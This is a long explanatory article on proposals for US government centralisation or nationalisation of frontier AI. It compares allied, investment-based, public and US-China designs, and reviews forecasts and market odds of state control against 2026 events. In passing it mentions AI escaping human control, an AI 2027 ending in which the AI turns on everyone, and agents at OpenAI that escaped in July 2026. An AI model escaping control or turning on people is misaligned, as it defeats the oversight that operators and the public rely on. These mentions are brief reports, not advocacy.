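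Forethought thinks centralisation is "probably net bad", but it is very uncertain and warns that nobody should be very confident of the opposite. Its conclusion depends partly on its estimate that the chance of catastrophe from AI escaping human control is below 10%, which is lower than many researchers' estimates. Someone who put the chance at 50%, and believed a single project would actually slow down, could reasonably accept a greater risk of dictatorship in exchange for the slowdown.

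### Would a lead buy time for safety?

Speeding up AI development now could give a country time to pause later. Suppose American labs are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and pooling their resources would extend that lead by a year. The joint project could then stop for twelve months at the most dangerous point, when AI was about to surpass people, and still be six months ahead. Aschenbrenner calls this spending some of the lead.

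The calculation works only if China doesn't react. If Beijing pooled its own labs' chips in response, some of the extra year would disappear, and if its spies copied the weights, the whole lead might disappear. American politics could also get in the way, because a government that had founded the project to beat China would struggle to tell voters it was stopping for a year.

The leaders of a national project might also overestimate their rivals' progress. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that several Manhattan Project scientists later said they had rushed because they overestimated German and Soviet progress, and thinks something similar happened when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Commentators called the release a "Sputnik moment", though later analysis suggested that a model that good was in line with existing trends. The analysts who track China should therefore not work for the people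 building AGI, who would have an interest in alarming reports.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes a harsher objection. A country that reached superintelligence first might dominate the others or lose control of its creation, and its rivals could accept neither. They would therefore try to stop it beforehand, starting with spying and cyberattacks on training runs. If those failed, they might threaten or attack the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If they are right, a visible project to win the race would invite sabotage, and the most dangerous period would be while it was ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse takes the possibility seriously enough to want plans for a nuclear threat.

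Sabotage is harder than the theory suggests, even though a single site that uses more electricity than New York City would be easy to find. Beijing would need to know how close the project was to AGI, and it might overestimate or underestimate this. Destroying a data centre would not destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere, and bombing one in Texas would risk war with a nuclear power.

Centralisation would probably worsen a danger that already exists with private development. Mythos alarmed Beijing even though a private company had built it. But Chinese officials can tell themselves that Anthropic is a business with products to sell, which they could not say about a programme whose declared purpose was to reach AGI before China.

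Hastings-Woodhouse proposes the verification project to address this danger. If the United States stopped because the next model looked too dangerous, it would need to show China the evidence and propose a treaty that both sides could verify. Such a treaty would be harder to verify than a nuclear one, because inspectors can measure uranium enrichment, but a data centre carries no physical trace of what its chips have computed. One solution is to build controls into the chips, and one group that has designed such chips thinks it could produce prototypes in about 18 months. Other countries could take part because the work would not require the AGI project's secrets. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways to monitor nuclear explosions while they were still adding to their arsenals.

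### Faster or slower?

A project designed to win a race could bring the largest American training run forward by about a year, and nearly all of that gain would come from pooling the companies' resources. To keep the gain, the project would have to take much less than a year to merge competing companies, get security clearances for their staff, move them to secure buildings and make their software work together. The Genesis Mission, which needed no merger, took eight months to get from Trump's order to its first large group of projects.

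More money can't speed up some of the work. Berg and Ho point out that a much larger training run first needs a series of smaller trial runs, done one after another. Forethought adds that a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. These drawbacks matter more when nobody is sure how to reach the goal, as the planners of Japan's Fifth Generation project discovered.

A project started in peacetime, with reluctant labs and a divided Congress, would probably slow American AI development for its first year or two. If AGI is as close as Aschenbrenner thinks, that could be most of the time left before it arrives. A project started after an attack or a catastrophe, with willing researchers and a president prepared to claim the chips, could well speed up the most advanced work. In both cases the public would probably get new models later, because the chips that now serve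 customers would be used to train the next model.

Hastings-Woodhouse's version is designed to move more slowly, but it would do so only if its leaders obeyed the rules. A project would be easiest to create in an emergency, which is also when its leaders would be under the most pressure to break those rules. For example, a president who had just taken the country's chips because China seemed close to AGI would have to accept a board's decision to stop. The board would base that decision on a safety case, which nobody yet knows how to write.

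## Allied, international and public alternatives to a national project

A single American project would put the most capable AI under one government's control. Researchers have proposed four main alternatives, which differ in who pays, who decides and who benefits.

| Design | Who pays | Who decides | Who gets the models | What happens to private labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied partnership | The United States, its allies, companies and investors | The US government, after consulting the others | Member countries | They join, or make do with older chips |
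| Open global investment | Private and state investors worldwide | Company boards and shareholders, within limits set by the host government | Customers the host government allows | They stay private and take foreign shareholders |
| Public AI | Taxpayers in one country | Government agencies | Agencies and researchers, perhaps the public | They carry on, under rules like those for utilities |
| Plan A | Mostly companies | The United States and China together | Everyone, though the weights stay secret | They keep training, but publish their methods |

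### An allied partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, allied democracies and the leading companies to carry out the largest training runs. The paper also proposes stricter national rules, an international inspection agency and an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries that accept inspection.

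People often call a joint international AI project a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Belfield prefers the F-35 fighter as a model because AI, unlike most particle physics, has military uses. The United States leads the F-35 programme and Lockheed Martin builds the aircraft. Allies pay to join at one of three levels, which determine how much technology they receive and how early they get planes. The programme is also notorious for delays and cost overruns.

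The partnership would first order the next generation of AI chips in advance, since other buyers would already have claimed the current one. It would build a computing cluster in the United States, guarded by American security agencies, and train one pilot model. If that went well, the members would decide every year or two whether to pay for a bigger one. They could use the model through a central service, or a licensed operator in each country could receive the weights and adapt them. Private labs could legally compete, but chipmakers would sell their best chips first, and eventually perhaps only, to the partnership, so a lab outside it could not train a frontier model.

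Allies would have limited say in such a partnership. Belfield considers several voting systems but expects the United States to reject them because it could be outvoted. Members could still object or leave. A threat to leave would be serious coming from the Netherlands or Taiwan, whose companies ASML and TSMC are essential to making advanced chips.

Belfield compares the allied project with a private and a national one on seven properties, and ranks it first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are judgments, and the one about peace is the most debatable. Belfield argues that China would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because an American president would struggle to bring several governments into a secret plan. That is plausible, but China would also face a coalition that controlled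 nearly all the world's advanced chips and was determined to shut it out.

The cost argument for developing AI with allies has weakened. In 2024 Belfield expected that even the largest firms would be staking their survival on a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Four American companies together now spend that much every year, so the United States hardly needs its allies' money, though it still needs their chip factories.

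### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving development to one or more companies and letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in them. The host government, probably the American one, would set safety rules and could stop a product or pause development. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the companies, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo", but with wider ownership and stronger promises.

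In Bostrom's illustration, shares could carry different numbers of votes. Anyone may buy one-vote shares, but shares with 10 or 1,000 votes might go only to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, with some of the most powerful reserved for founders. A limit of perhaps 20% per country would stop any one of them from buying control.

Investors would also need protection from the host government. A company could put some of its data centres abroad, or give several countries a shared off switch. If nine countries held keys, the machines might run until six withdrew approval. Bostrom relies even more on self-interest, arguing that influential shareholders will oppose a seizure and that a rival state that expects a share of the profits has less reason to sabotage the work.

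Bostrom also argues that this would be fairer than an American state project, using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. If they shared a national project equally and everyone else got nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for world share ownership is lower, at 0.90 to 0.92.

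Both distributions are extremely unequal, and the comparison works better for money than for power. Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public is a step towards Bostrom's model, but its founders will keep a majority of the vote on most matters, so a Korean pension fund could be entitled to a good part of the profits and still lose every vote.

The main criticism is that no government can make the promise credibly. Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, reports Bostrom's reply that this affects how likely the model is, not whether it is desirable, and that strong demand for American bonds shows investors still trust the United States to keep its financial commitments. The argument from bonds looks weak after 2026, because an investor can expect Washington to repay its debts and still doubt, after the way it treated Anthropic, that it will leave an AI company alone. Trump's June memorandum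 tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which troops depend, so Washington would also be very unlikely to give foreign governments that power through the shared off switch.

Algon also relays an objection from Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk, that the model would reward lab leaders and early investors for endangering everyone. Bostrom answers that it would be wrong to punish people financially after the fact for following their incentives, and that blame is a better tool. Higher taxes would be compatible with the model, though not taxes close to 100%.

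### Public AI

Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, want the American government to build its own AI while private labs continue their work. The government would own data centres, run its own cloud service, organise public data for training and hire staff to develop models. The Genesis Mission falls well short of this because it relies on companies' models and partly on their computers.

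They would also regulate private AI companies much as the United States once regulated railways. Congress barred railways from owning the coal they carried, so they could not squeeze out other mines. A similar rule for AI would separate chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers. Google, which does all three, would have to break itself up. Companies would have to serve all customers on equal terms. The law would also limit foreign ownership, which is the opposite of what Bostrom wants.

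Part of Sitaraman and Pascal's case is that a government with its own models need not give in to a supplier. They also think that if a model turns out to be extremely dangerous, public employees in a classified building should be the first to encounter it, because they have less reason than a company to rush it to market.

Lockwood (2024), who works in the AI infrastructure business, argues in *A critique of the call for public AI* that Sitaraman and Pascal's plan for public AI is out of touch. Sitaraman and Pascal expect to hire "affordable" staff who care about the mission, but Lockwood says people who can train frontier models are among the most expensive employees in the world. Lockwood also argues that most of the money would go on duplicating existing data centres, and that the government's own supercomputing programmes succeeded by working closely with contractors. Sitaraman and Pascal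 anticipated some of these objections in their paper, arguing that public AI would add to private investment without replacing it, that the US government managed the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and that rebuilding the government's technical ability is worthwhile in itself.

Lockwood is probably right about the cost of competing at the frontier. Congress has already refused a far smaller request for the Energy Department's AI work. Events have supported Sitaraman and Pascal more than Lockwood on independence. Lockwood asked when a major technology company had ever withheld something critical over a disagreement with the government, and could not imagine a successful one doing so. Anthropic came close in its dispute with the Pentagon. But the Pentagon largely replaced it within months, so buying from several labs may provide much of the same independence for far less money. A smaller public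 programme, with enough computers and staff to test private models properly, would avoid most of Lockwood's objections.

### Europe and Britain

Governments elsewhere are trying several versions of public AI. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) examines nine cases, including Britain, India, Japan and the European Union. Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence* lists the paper's four approaches: outsourcing, collaboration across networks, fusion of state and company, and public options like the one Sitaraman wants for the United States.

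The largest European idea was a shared laboratory modelled on CERN. Belfield cites a 2024 report that the European Commission was considering €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years, and thinks this could become the core of an allied project without the United States. The plan the Commission announced in February 2025 was mainly for computing capacity. It wanted to raise €200 billion in public and private investment, including a €20 billion fund for a few very large data centres that companies and scientists could share. Britain's plan is smaller. In 2025 the government set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support British AI firms.

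These figures are launch budgets, not actual spending, and neither would fund a frontier lab for long. Even the €100 billion would have been €14–20 billion a year, a fraction of what Anthropic alone has promised to spend on compute.

The export-control order of June 2026 gave European governments a better reason to spend on AI. But a European data centre full of Nvidia chips would still depend on American export licences. To be independent, Europe would need its own models and a secure supply of chips, which are harder to obtain than money for data centres.

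### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published a much more ambitious proposal, *AI 2040*. Its main scenario, Plan A, describes the policy the group recommends and what it thinks would follow. In this scenario, government action delays superintelligence from 2030 until 2040.

In the Plan A scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing to build more capable AI. They take joint control of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides inspect. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the forecasters expect the two countries to find about 98.5% of existing chips. The forecasters also calculate that a country hiding the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. After a pause of about six months, training resumes under a limit on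 model capability, which the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop again, when models are about as capable as the cleverest people, and use those models to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

The *AI 2040 transparency plan* would let companies keep their data centres and go on selling AI, but would make almost all their research public. It separates data centres that serve customers from those used for research. Anyone could buy time in a research centre, run experiments on the latest models and read nearly everything the labs had learned. Dozens of companies could then catch up. A lab would also gain less from a risky shortcut, because its competitors would see it at once.

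Only the weights and some data would stay secret. To make theft harder, the plan would limit the data leaving a research centre to about one megabyte a second and require a copy of that data to be published. A five-terabyte model file could still leave in about 58 days at that speed, so inspectors would also have to recognise stolen weights disguised as other data. The forecasters guess that about 67% of advances in AI methods would leak to secret projects, against 14% if researchers worked in sealed buildings. They accept the leaks because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects, and they think outside experts would catch many of the regulators' mistakes.

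The most damaging criticism is that the plan has no rules for settling disputes between the two governments short of destroying each other's AI computers. Either government could do this, but it would lose its own computers in return. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that countries will not accept this arrangement without such rules. Experts may never agree on whether a training run is dangerous, whereas radar can show that a missile is in the air. One of the forecasters replied that they had debated how much structure to propose, would gladly adopt a better one, and still thought their version a great improvement on the present. That is a fair reply, but a senior official in Beijing or Washington would probably want the missing rules before signing.

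The critic also fears that governments able to inspect nearly all AI computing could read most of what people do with it. The forecaster answered that the other likely futures are worse for privacy, and that the plan would still work if many more conversations went unrecorded.

### One dangerous model under each design

Suppose a new model can guide a competent biology student through making a dangerous virus, but would also speed up vaccine research. American officials think its safeguards are good enough for release, while British and Chinese experts do not.

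In the allied partnership, Britain would present its evidence, but the United States would decide, and China would have no say. Britain could refuse to let its licensed operator run the model, or leave the partnership, but neither step would protect it from a virus made in another member country.

Under open global investment, the company's board would decide whether to release the model, and it could hold the model back even though the US government had no objection. British and Chinese funds could vote their shares, but shareholders seldom meet in time to stop a launch, and the founders might outvote them. The British and Chinese governments could still ban the model in their own countries, whereas the US government could have blocked it everywhere if its officials had been the ones who were worried.

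With public AI, the head of an American agency would decide whether to release the government's own model and might have to defend the decision to Congress. Sitaraman and Pascal's economic rules would not stop a private lab from releasing a similar model. Their equal-treatment rule could even hinder cautious releases. Anthropic had a good reason to discriminate between customers when it gave Mythos only to chosen defenders, and a law would need an exception for such cases.

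Under Plan A, the dispute would be public from the start because outsiders could study the model and publish their findings. British scientists might persuade people, but their government would have little power. The American and Chinese regulators would try to agree, and if they failed, the question would go to the two presidents. In the scenario, a similar dispute arises in 2031 over a Chinese method that lets models keep learning after release. The presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that also binds the United States. China's experts would therefore have real influence only under Plan A, and even then the outcome would be uncertain.

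### How the designs compare

| Test | Allied partnership | Open global investment | Public AI | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow to set up, possibly fast later | Close to today's pace | Little effect on private labs | Much slower, on purpose |
| Safety | Good if the members use their lead to be careful | Depends on the host's rules | Better public testing, but the race goes on | Best, if inspection works |
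| Legitimacy | Several democracies, with one in charge | Broad ownership, mostly by the rich | Voters of one country | Wide benefits, two governments in charge |
| Risk of provoking rivals | High, since it shuts China out | Lower, if rivals may invest | Low unless it becomes a race for AGI | Low while the deal lasts |
| Feasibility | Hard | Easiest | Easy only on a small scale | Very hard |

The designs that would change least are the easiest to adopt. Open global investment needs no new institution, and Algon estimates that governments and companies could set it up in months, compared with years for an international project. But if there were several companies, they would still race one another, and Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or many. Plan A addresses the race directly. Its inspections are meant to work even if the world's two most powerful governments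 don't trust each other, but each would still have to let the other's auditors into its data centres.

Governments could also combine parts of the designs. A public testing laboratory would be useful under any of them, and allies could agree on common tests years before they agreed to train a model together.

### Would a state share a decisive technology?

If AGI brings overwhelming military and economic power, the leading country may not want to share it. Belfield admits that the United States might refuse, but replies that it would then have to fund a costlier and more difficult project alone. In a joint project, it could still keep first access and the largest benefit, as in the F-35 programme. The United States has excluded allies before. Britain gave the Manhattan Project research and scientists, but the United States shut it out after the war. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cut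 off allies as well as rivals.

Bostrom's model requires less of governments, because a government can let foreigners share the profits while restricting what the company sells them. Bostrom concedes that these restrictions would probably lead China to continue its own projects. He hopes only that owning shares would make China a little less desperate to win, but dividends would be poor compensation for a country that felt militarily threatened.

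Plan A is the most demanding of these alternatives. *Total research transparency would be nice*, which is sympathetic to the plan, points out that companies would have to give up their intellectual property and the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. The forecasters reply that a lead is worth little to a government that can't control what it is building, and that several more shocks like Mythos would persuade Washington of this. They also argue that the country falling behind has more reason to want a deal. That is currently China, so the United States would be harder to persuade. According to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, the forecasters put the chance of Plan A happening at 3 to 15%.

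## Forecasts of state control and how they compare with events

Most predictions of what the US government will do fall between ordinary regulation and a takeover of the AI labs. The most detailed early prediction dates from 2024, so it can be compared with some of what has happened since.

### Gradual control

In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, two AI governance researchers, predicted that the US government would gradually gain control of frontier AI labs, which they called soft nationalisation. They were partly responding to Aschenbrenner, who expected a single national project by 2027 or 2028.

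Cheng and Katzke start from the government's long-standing aim of staying ahead in military technology. Private American labs lead in AI, and AI will affect the balance of power, so officials will want influence over the labs. But officials can get most of that influence without owning the labs. Rules on who labs can sell to can keep a model from a rival country, and contracts can put it on classified networks, while investors keep paying for the research. A takeover would end the competition that many officials credit for the American lead, and it would provoke lawsuits and lobbying. It would also mean separating labs from companies such as Google, whose other businesses depend on them. Cheng and Katzke therefore expect officials to add milder measures one at a time and to take ownership only as a last resort.

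Critics replied that these obstacles matter only to a government that sees AI as a normal industry, and that a president who believed superintelligence was close and dangerous would find the money and the votes. Cheng and Katzke answered that even a frightened government may want control over only a few things, such as hacking and Chinese access, and that ownership would add little to that control. Their argument is strong for theft or foreign access but weaker if the danger comes from training itself, because officials would then need a say in everyday research decisions, which is close to running the lab.

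### The levers, checked against events

Cheng and Katzke list 13 sets of policy levers, each with options ranging from mild to severe. In the table, "used" means federal officials applied at least one option in the set to the AI industry, even through a voluntary scheme.

| Set of levers | By December 2026 | Nearest event |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Used | Voluntary tests before release |
| Management | Unused | No government seat on a lab's board |
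| Contracts and joint projects | Used | Classified-network agreements, Genesis Mission |
| Limits on development | Used, then dropped | Biden's reporting duty ended in January 2025 |
| Limits on customers | Used | Export licences for Anthropic's models, vetted partners for GPT-5.6 |
| Limits on uses | Unused | The Pentagon demanded fewer limits |
| Limits on compute | Used | Chip export controls, but no rationing at home |
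| Rules for staff | Used briefly | Anthropic's foreign employees lost its newest models for two weeks |
| Control of research | Unused | No known order classifying a lab's own research |
| Cybersecurity rules | Unused outside government work | Security help for willing labs |
| Containment rules | Unused | No compulsory off switch |
| Shareholding | Threatened | Trump said he "might" take stakes |
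| Special taxes and profit caps | Unused | Sanders's bill stayed in committee |

Officials have used five of the 13 sets, dropped a sixth and talked about a seventh. That is a reasonable result, but the forecast gets little credit for testing, contracts and chip controls, which had all begun by the end of 2024. All three have grown since. CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre, describes nine supercomputers that the Energy Department planned with technology companies, and AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped shipping AI chips to four Southeast Asian countries in November after Washington tightened its restrictions. The other two kinds of control, over customers and staff, are new, and both began with the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June.

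The sets are also so broad that almost any government activity would count. One early reader objected that ordinary contracts and some forms of oversight should not really be called soft nationalisation, and Cheng and Katzke largely agreed.

They also made a narrower prediction that is easier to test, that the United States would not choose to slow frontier development without an international agreement that included China. So far this has held. Officials took Fable 5 off the market for eighteen days and held back GPT-5.6, but there is no public sign that they stopped anyone from training a model.

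The list's one large gap is that it doesn't include punishing an American lab by excluding it as a supplier, as the Pentagon did to Anthropic. In *OpenAI-DoW Deal*, written during that dispute, the British research institute BISI correctly predicted that Anthropic would go to court quickly, but wrongly predicted that the case would test the government's powers under the Defense Production Act.

Cheng and Katzke also described a scenario in which the United States restricts where its top AI researchers may travel, to stop China and Saudi Arabia from hiring them. China, not the United States, imposed such controls in 2026.

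### The government in AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional lab that leads the world in AI, and it contains the most specific account of how officials might behave.

In February 2027, OpenBrain shows the government a model that hacks almost as well as the best human hackers and can run as thousands of copies. A White House staffer drafts a memo with options up to full nationalisation. The president's advisers, who come from the technology industry, warn that nationalisation would destroy what makes the company valuable, and he only adds security terms to OpenBrain's Pentagon contract. Chinese spies steal the model almost immediately. Military and intelligence officers then join the lab's security team. By May its staff need clearances, and some foreigners and safety advocates lose their jobs as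 a result. In August, officials plan to use the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain its competitors' data centres if China catches up. That would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%.

The short version of AI 2027 describes a story with two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing and the government deploys its AI throughout the armed forces, until the AI turns on everyone. In the other, the government merges the leading AI projects and brings in outside researchers, and a joint committee of company leaders and officials ends up controlling a superintelligence.

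Hacking ability pushed AI up the government's agenda in April 2026, earlier than the scenario's date of February 2027. Anthropic also kept Mythos Preview from the public, much as OpenBrain does with its model. The politics turned out very differently. In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps the president's support and its rivals fail to get it slowed down. In reality, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, and calls from Amazon and other companies preceded the order that took Anthropic's models offline. The scenario assumes one dominant lab and a quiet partnership with the government, whereas 2026 had several strong labs and a public lawsuit. Officials could risk a dispute with one lab because they had others to turn to.

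In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), two of the scenario's writers found that progress on its measurable predictions for 2025 had run at about 65% of the forecast pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. Those figures mostly concern AI capabilities, computing and money, so they don't measure the accuracy of the scenario's account of government.

### Informal control and the four American triggers

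Some AI safety writers argue that the debate about nationalisation overlooks an easier way for the government to gain control over AI labs. Two officials could visit each lab, say their superiors want to follow its progress, and hint that Congress might get involved if it refused. These writers think export laws are broad enough that a lab would be foolish to refuse. If officials took AGI seriously, they could then increase their control as it approached.

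These writers think state control could be very good or very bad. Fewer groups would have an AGI, so there would be fewer chances for someone to misuse it or lose control of it. But state control could also give dangerous leaders enormous power and turn a race between companies into one between hostile governments. The writers conclude that the question deserves far more analysis than it gets, particularly because publicising the case for state control might bring it about.

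Events have largely matched the prediction about method. The White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed within days, when the industry had just seen what an export letter could do. But the government has little capacity for this work. In June Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had joined OpenAI, said that roughly 15 people were improvising AI policy, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in that claim, but a group that size could make phone calls and write letters much more easily than it could run a lab.

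The Cairo Review likewise expects control to grow through improvised responses to crises more than through legislation, and by December Congress had passed none of the main bills on frontier models. The essay identifies four triggers that could move Washington from oversight towards directing the labs' work, or beyond:

- **A capability shock.** A model crosses a widely recognised threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning. Mythos was an early case.
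- **Loss of visibility.** Officials learn too late about a big training run or a jump in ability, or cannot assess it themselves. OpenAI's escaped agents in July came close, since the warning signs dated from May.
- **Military dependence.** The armed forces rely on a model so heavily that they demand guaranteed access and the power to override the company. The Pentagon made that demand of Anthropic, then reduced its dependence by changing suppliers.
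- **A geopolitical shock.** China makes a breakthrough, finds a large source of computing abroad, or combines frontier models with its military in a way that threatens the American lead. Nothing on that scale has publicly happened.

Two of the four have therefore partly occurred, and a third eased when other labs were willing to sell. The result was temporary restrictions and voluntary reviews, which suggests that a single moderate shock is not enough for a takeover.

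### Probabilities

The most careful numerical forecast comes from a three-hour workshop that Anderson-Samways and Delaney describe in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025). Six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy considered who would build the first AI system able to speed up research on AI methods tenfold. Assuming that someone in the United States builds it by the end of 2035, they gave an average probability of 34% that a government-led project would do so. A project counts as government-led only if officials decide when training starts and stops and the government acquires the finished model.

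| How the government might lead the project | Probability |
|---|---|
| Coordinate several labs in a consortium | 14% |
| Hire one private contractor | 9% |
| Build it in a government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalise a lab's project midway | 4% |
| Legally compel one company | 3% |

The two coercive routes make up a fifth of the total. Participants expected officials to prefer a consortium because it would use talent from several companies without favoring one of them. They gave a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control a successful project.

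The 4% for nationalisation excludes cases where the government buys a lab before the final project begins, which count as a government laboratory, and cases where it seizes a model after training, which count as no government-led project. Several participants thought a late acquisition was more likely.

The participants were also very unsure, with an average 90% range of 11 to 61%. They saw data on 35 earlier American technologies, and the share led by the government varied widely between groups. It was 78% for very expensive projects but only 23% for past AI advances. With all five groups weighted equally, it was 59%. Eight participants raised their estimates slightly after seeing the data. The experts, at 40%, remained well above the forecasters, at 28%.

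The questions on public forecasting sites are simpler. Only three people had answered Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024), too few to mean much, and they gave a 75% chance to "soft nationalization" of some frontier company. Larger groups have answered related Metaculus questions, including *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*, which is about state ownership. The play-money site Manifold also has several, including *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* before 2030 and *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized*. Octagon AI tracks a prediction market on the same subject.

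| Site | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | The US government takes control of an AI company or project | Before 2029 | 20% |
| Metaculus | It requires clearances for those leading work on top models at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic | Before 2028 | 36% |
| Metaculus | The group that builds the first AGI belongs to a nationalised organisation | None | 12% |
| Octagon AI | The US government takes control of an AI company or project | Before 2030 | 40% |
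| Manifold | It gains dominant managerial authority over OpenAI or its major technologies | Before 2030 | 37% |
| Manifold | A top American lab is nationalised | By 2030 | 42% |

The market that Octagon AI follows jumped nine points on 18 April 2026, so its figure is from after that date. The Metaculus and Manifold odds are undated, and some may be from before the events of 2026.

The Manifold forecasts are hard to reconcile. Traders give a 42% chance that a top lab will be fully nationalised by 2030, but only a 44% chance that the United States or Britain will nationalise any frontier lab by 2035, although the second question covers an extra country and five more years. The market on OpenAI rose 15 points when Aschenbrenner published his essay, so traders were reacting to an argument as well as to events. Around 20 to 40% by the end of the decade is a fair summary of opinion on these sites,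 but the workshop's estimates for coercion suggest that the upper end is too high.

### What pushes towards a takeover and what holds it back

The four triggers all make state control more likely by making private control look dangerous to officials. Cost, law, talent and politics make state control less likely, and a crisis would weaken some of these obstacles more than others.

Money is probably the easiest obstacle to remove. Congress refused modest sums for AI in 2026 but approved trillions during the pandemic, and Anderson-Samways and Delaney think a major security shock could greatly increase what the government is willing to spend on AI. A consortium might need little public money if the companies kept paying. Legal limits would last longer, since a seizure needs a statute and compensation. But officials have shown that they can do a lot with an export letter before any court rules.

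Researchers can still quit, but not all of them oppose state involvement. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a statement in which about 1,337 employees of the main Western labs asked the US government to help pace AI progress. People who want a slowdown might stay in a state programme if it were designed to be careful rather than to win a race.

The companies' political power may be the most durable restraint on a government takeover. Their spending supports the stock market, and their cloud services run government systems and much of the economy. A takeover would set the government against the investors, customers and suppliers of some of the world's largest companies. The Cairo Review therefore predicts that labs will become more like defence contractors, privately owned but under close official direction. That would also suit the largest labs, because start-ups would struggle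 to meet heavy security rules.

### Shorter timelines

The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in November 2026, mainly because the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The project calculates that AI itself accounts for a speed-up of 1.7 times, which puts events five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. It now expects an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development, and gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

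If they are right, a government has little time to build anything, which four of the eleven workshop participants gave as a reason to doubt a government-led project. At the Genesis Mission's pace, a president who ordered a centralised project in January 2027 might still be choosing who would take part when a private lab reached the milestone. Officials may also miss the milestone's importance, because an AI that speeds up research is less alarming to outsiders than one that designs a weapon.

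Short timelines also make sudden intervention more likely. Capability shocks would come closer together, and each would give officials less time to wait for Congress. The risk of losing staff would also become a weaker restraint on intervention. In AI 2027, OpenBrain can tolerate losing staff over security clearances because AI does most of the research. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or a much slower pace across the industry, followed by an international agreement. Only governments could enforce these measures.

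Together, these effects probably lower the chance that a government builds the first such system and raise the chance that it takes control of one afterwards. They also make the current president's views matter more. Several administrations might make the decision over the workshop's ten-year horizon, but if the decisive period is 2027, the decision falls to Trump. He has said he would not nationalise the labs, but his officials have restricted them at a few hours' notice.

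These timelines could easily move again. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's middle estimate for AI that could replace a lab's software engineers at mid-2028, down from late 2029 three months earlier. However, slow forecasts have lately done worse than fast ones. Todd found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting world events, had underestimated AI progress the most. The workshop's 34% may therefore rest on an outdated view of AI, but it is hard to say which way to correct it, because faster progress would have some effects that raise the figure and others that lower it.

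### Two years of evidence

The absence of a takeover since 2024 is only weak evidence about whether one is coming. Suppose that at the end of 2024 one forecaster gave a takeover a 40% chance within five years and another gave it 5%, and each assumed a constant yearly risk. The first should have put about 18% on a takeover by the end of 2026, since 1 − 0.6^(2/5) ≈ 0.18, and the second about 2%. Both expected no takeover by then, so its absence favours the second forecast by only about 1.2 to 1.

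Two years of events can reveal more about the methods of state control. As Cheng and Katzke expected, officials have acted through contracts, export rules and requests, and they have applied each to particular companies at short notice. But most of the new controls date from a few months of 2026, under one president and after one model proved unusually good at hacking, so the pattern could change under a different president or in response to a different kind of danger.

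The forecasts may also influence the people they describe. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes Vice President JD Vance telling an interviewer that he had read the scenario. If officials come to believe a race with China is inevitable because a well-known forecast describes one, the forecast's later success would be weak evidence that the forecasters understood the world.

Some future events would help decide between the rival views much more than another year without a takeover would. Compulsory security clearances for lab researchers or a government seat on a lab's board would support the gradual account. The workshop's definition suggests a stricter test, which is whether an official has the authority to decide when a frontier training run starts and stops. As of early December 2026, no American official is publicly known to have that authority over a private lab.
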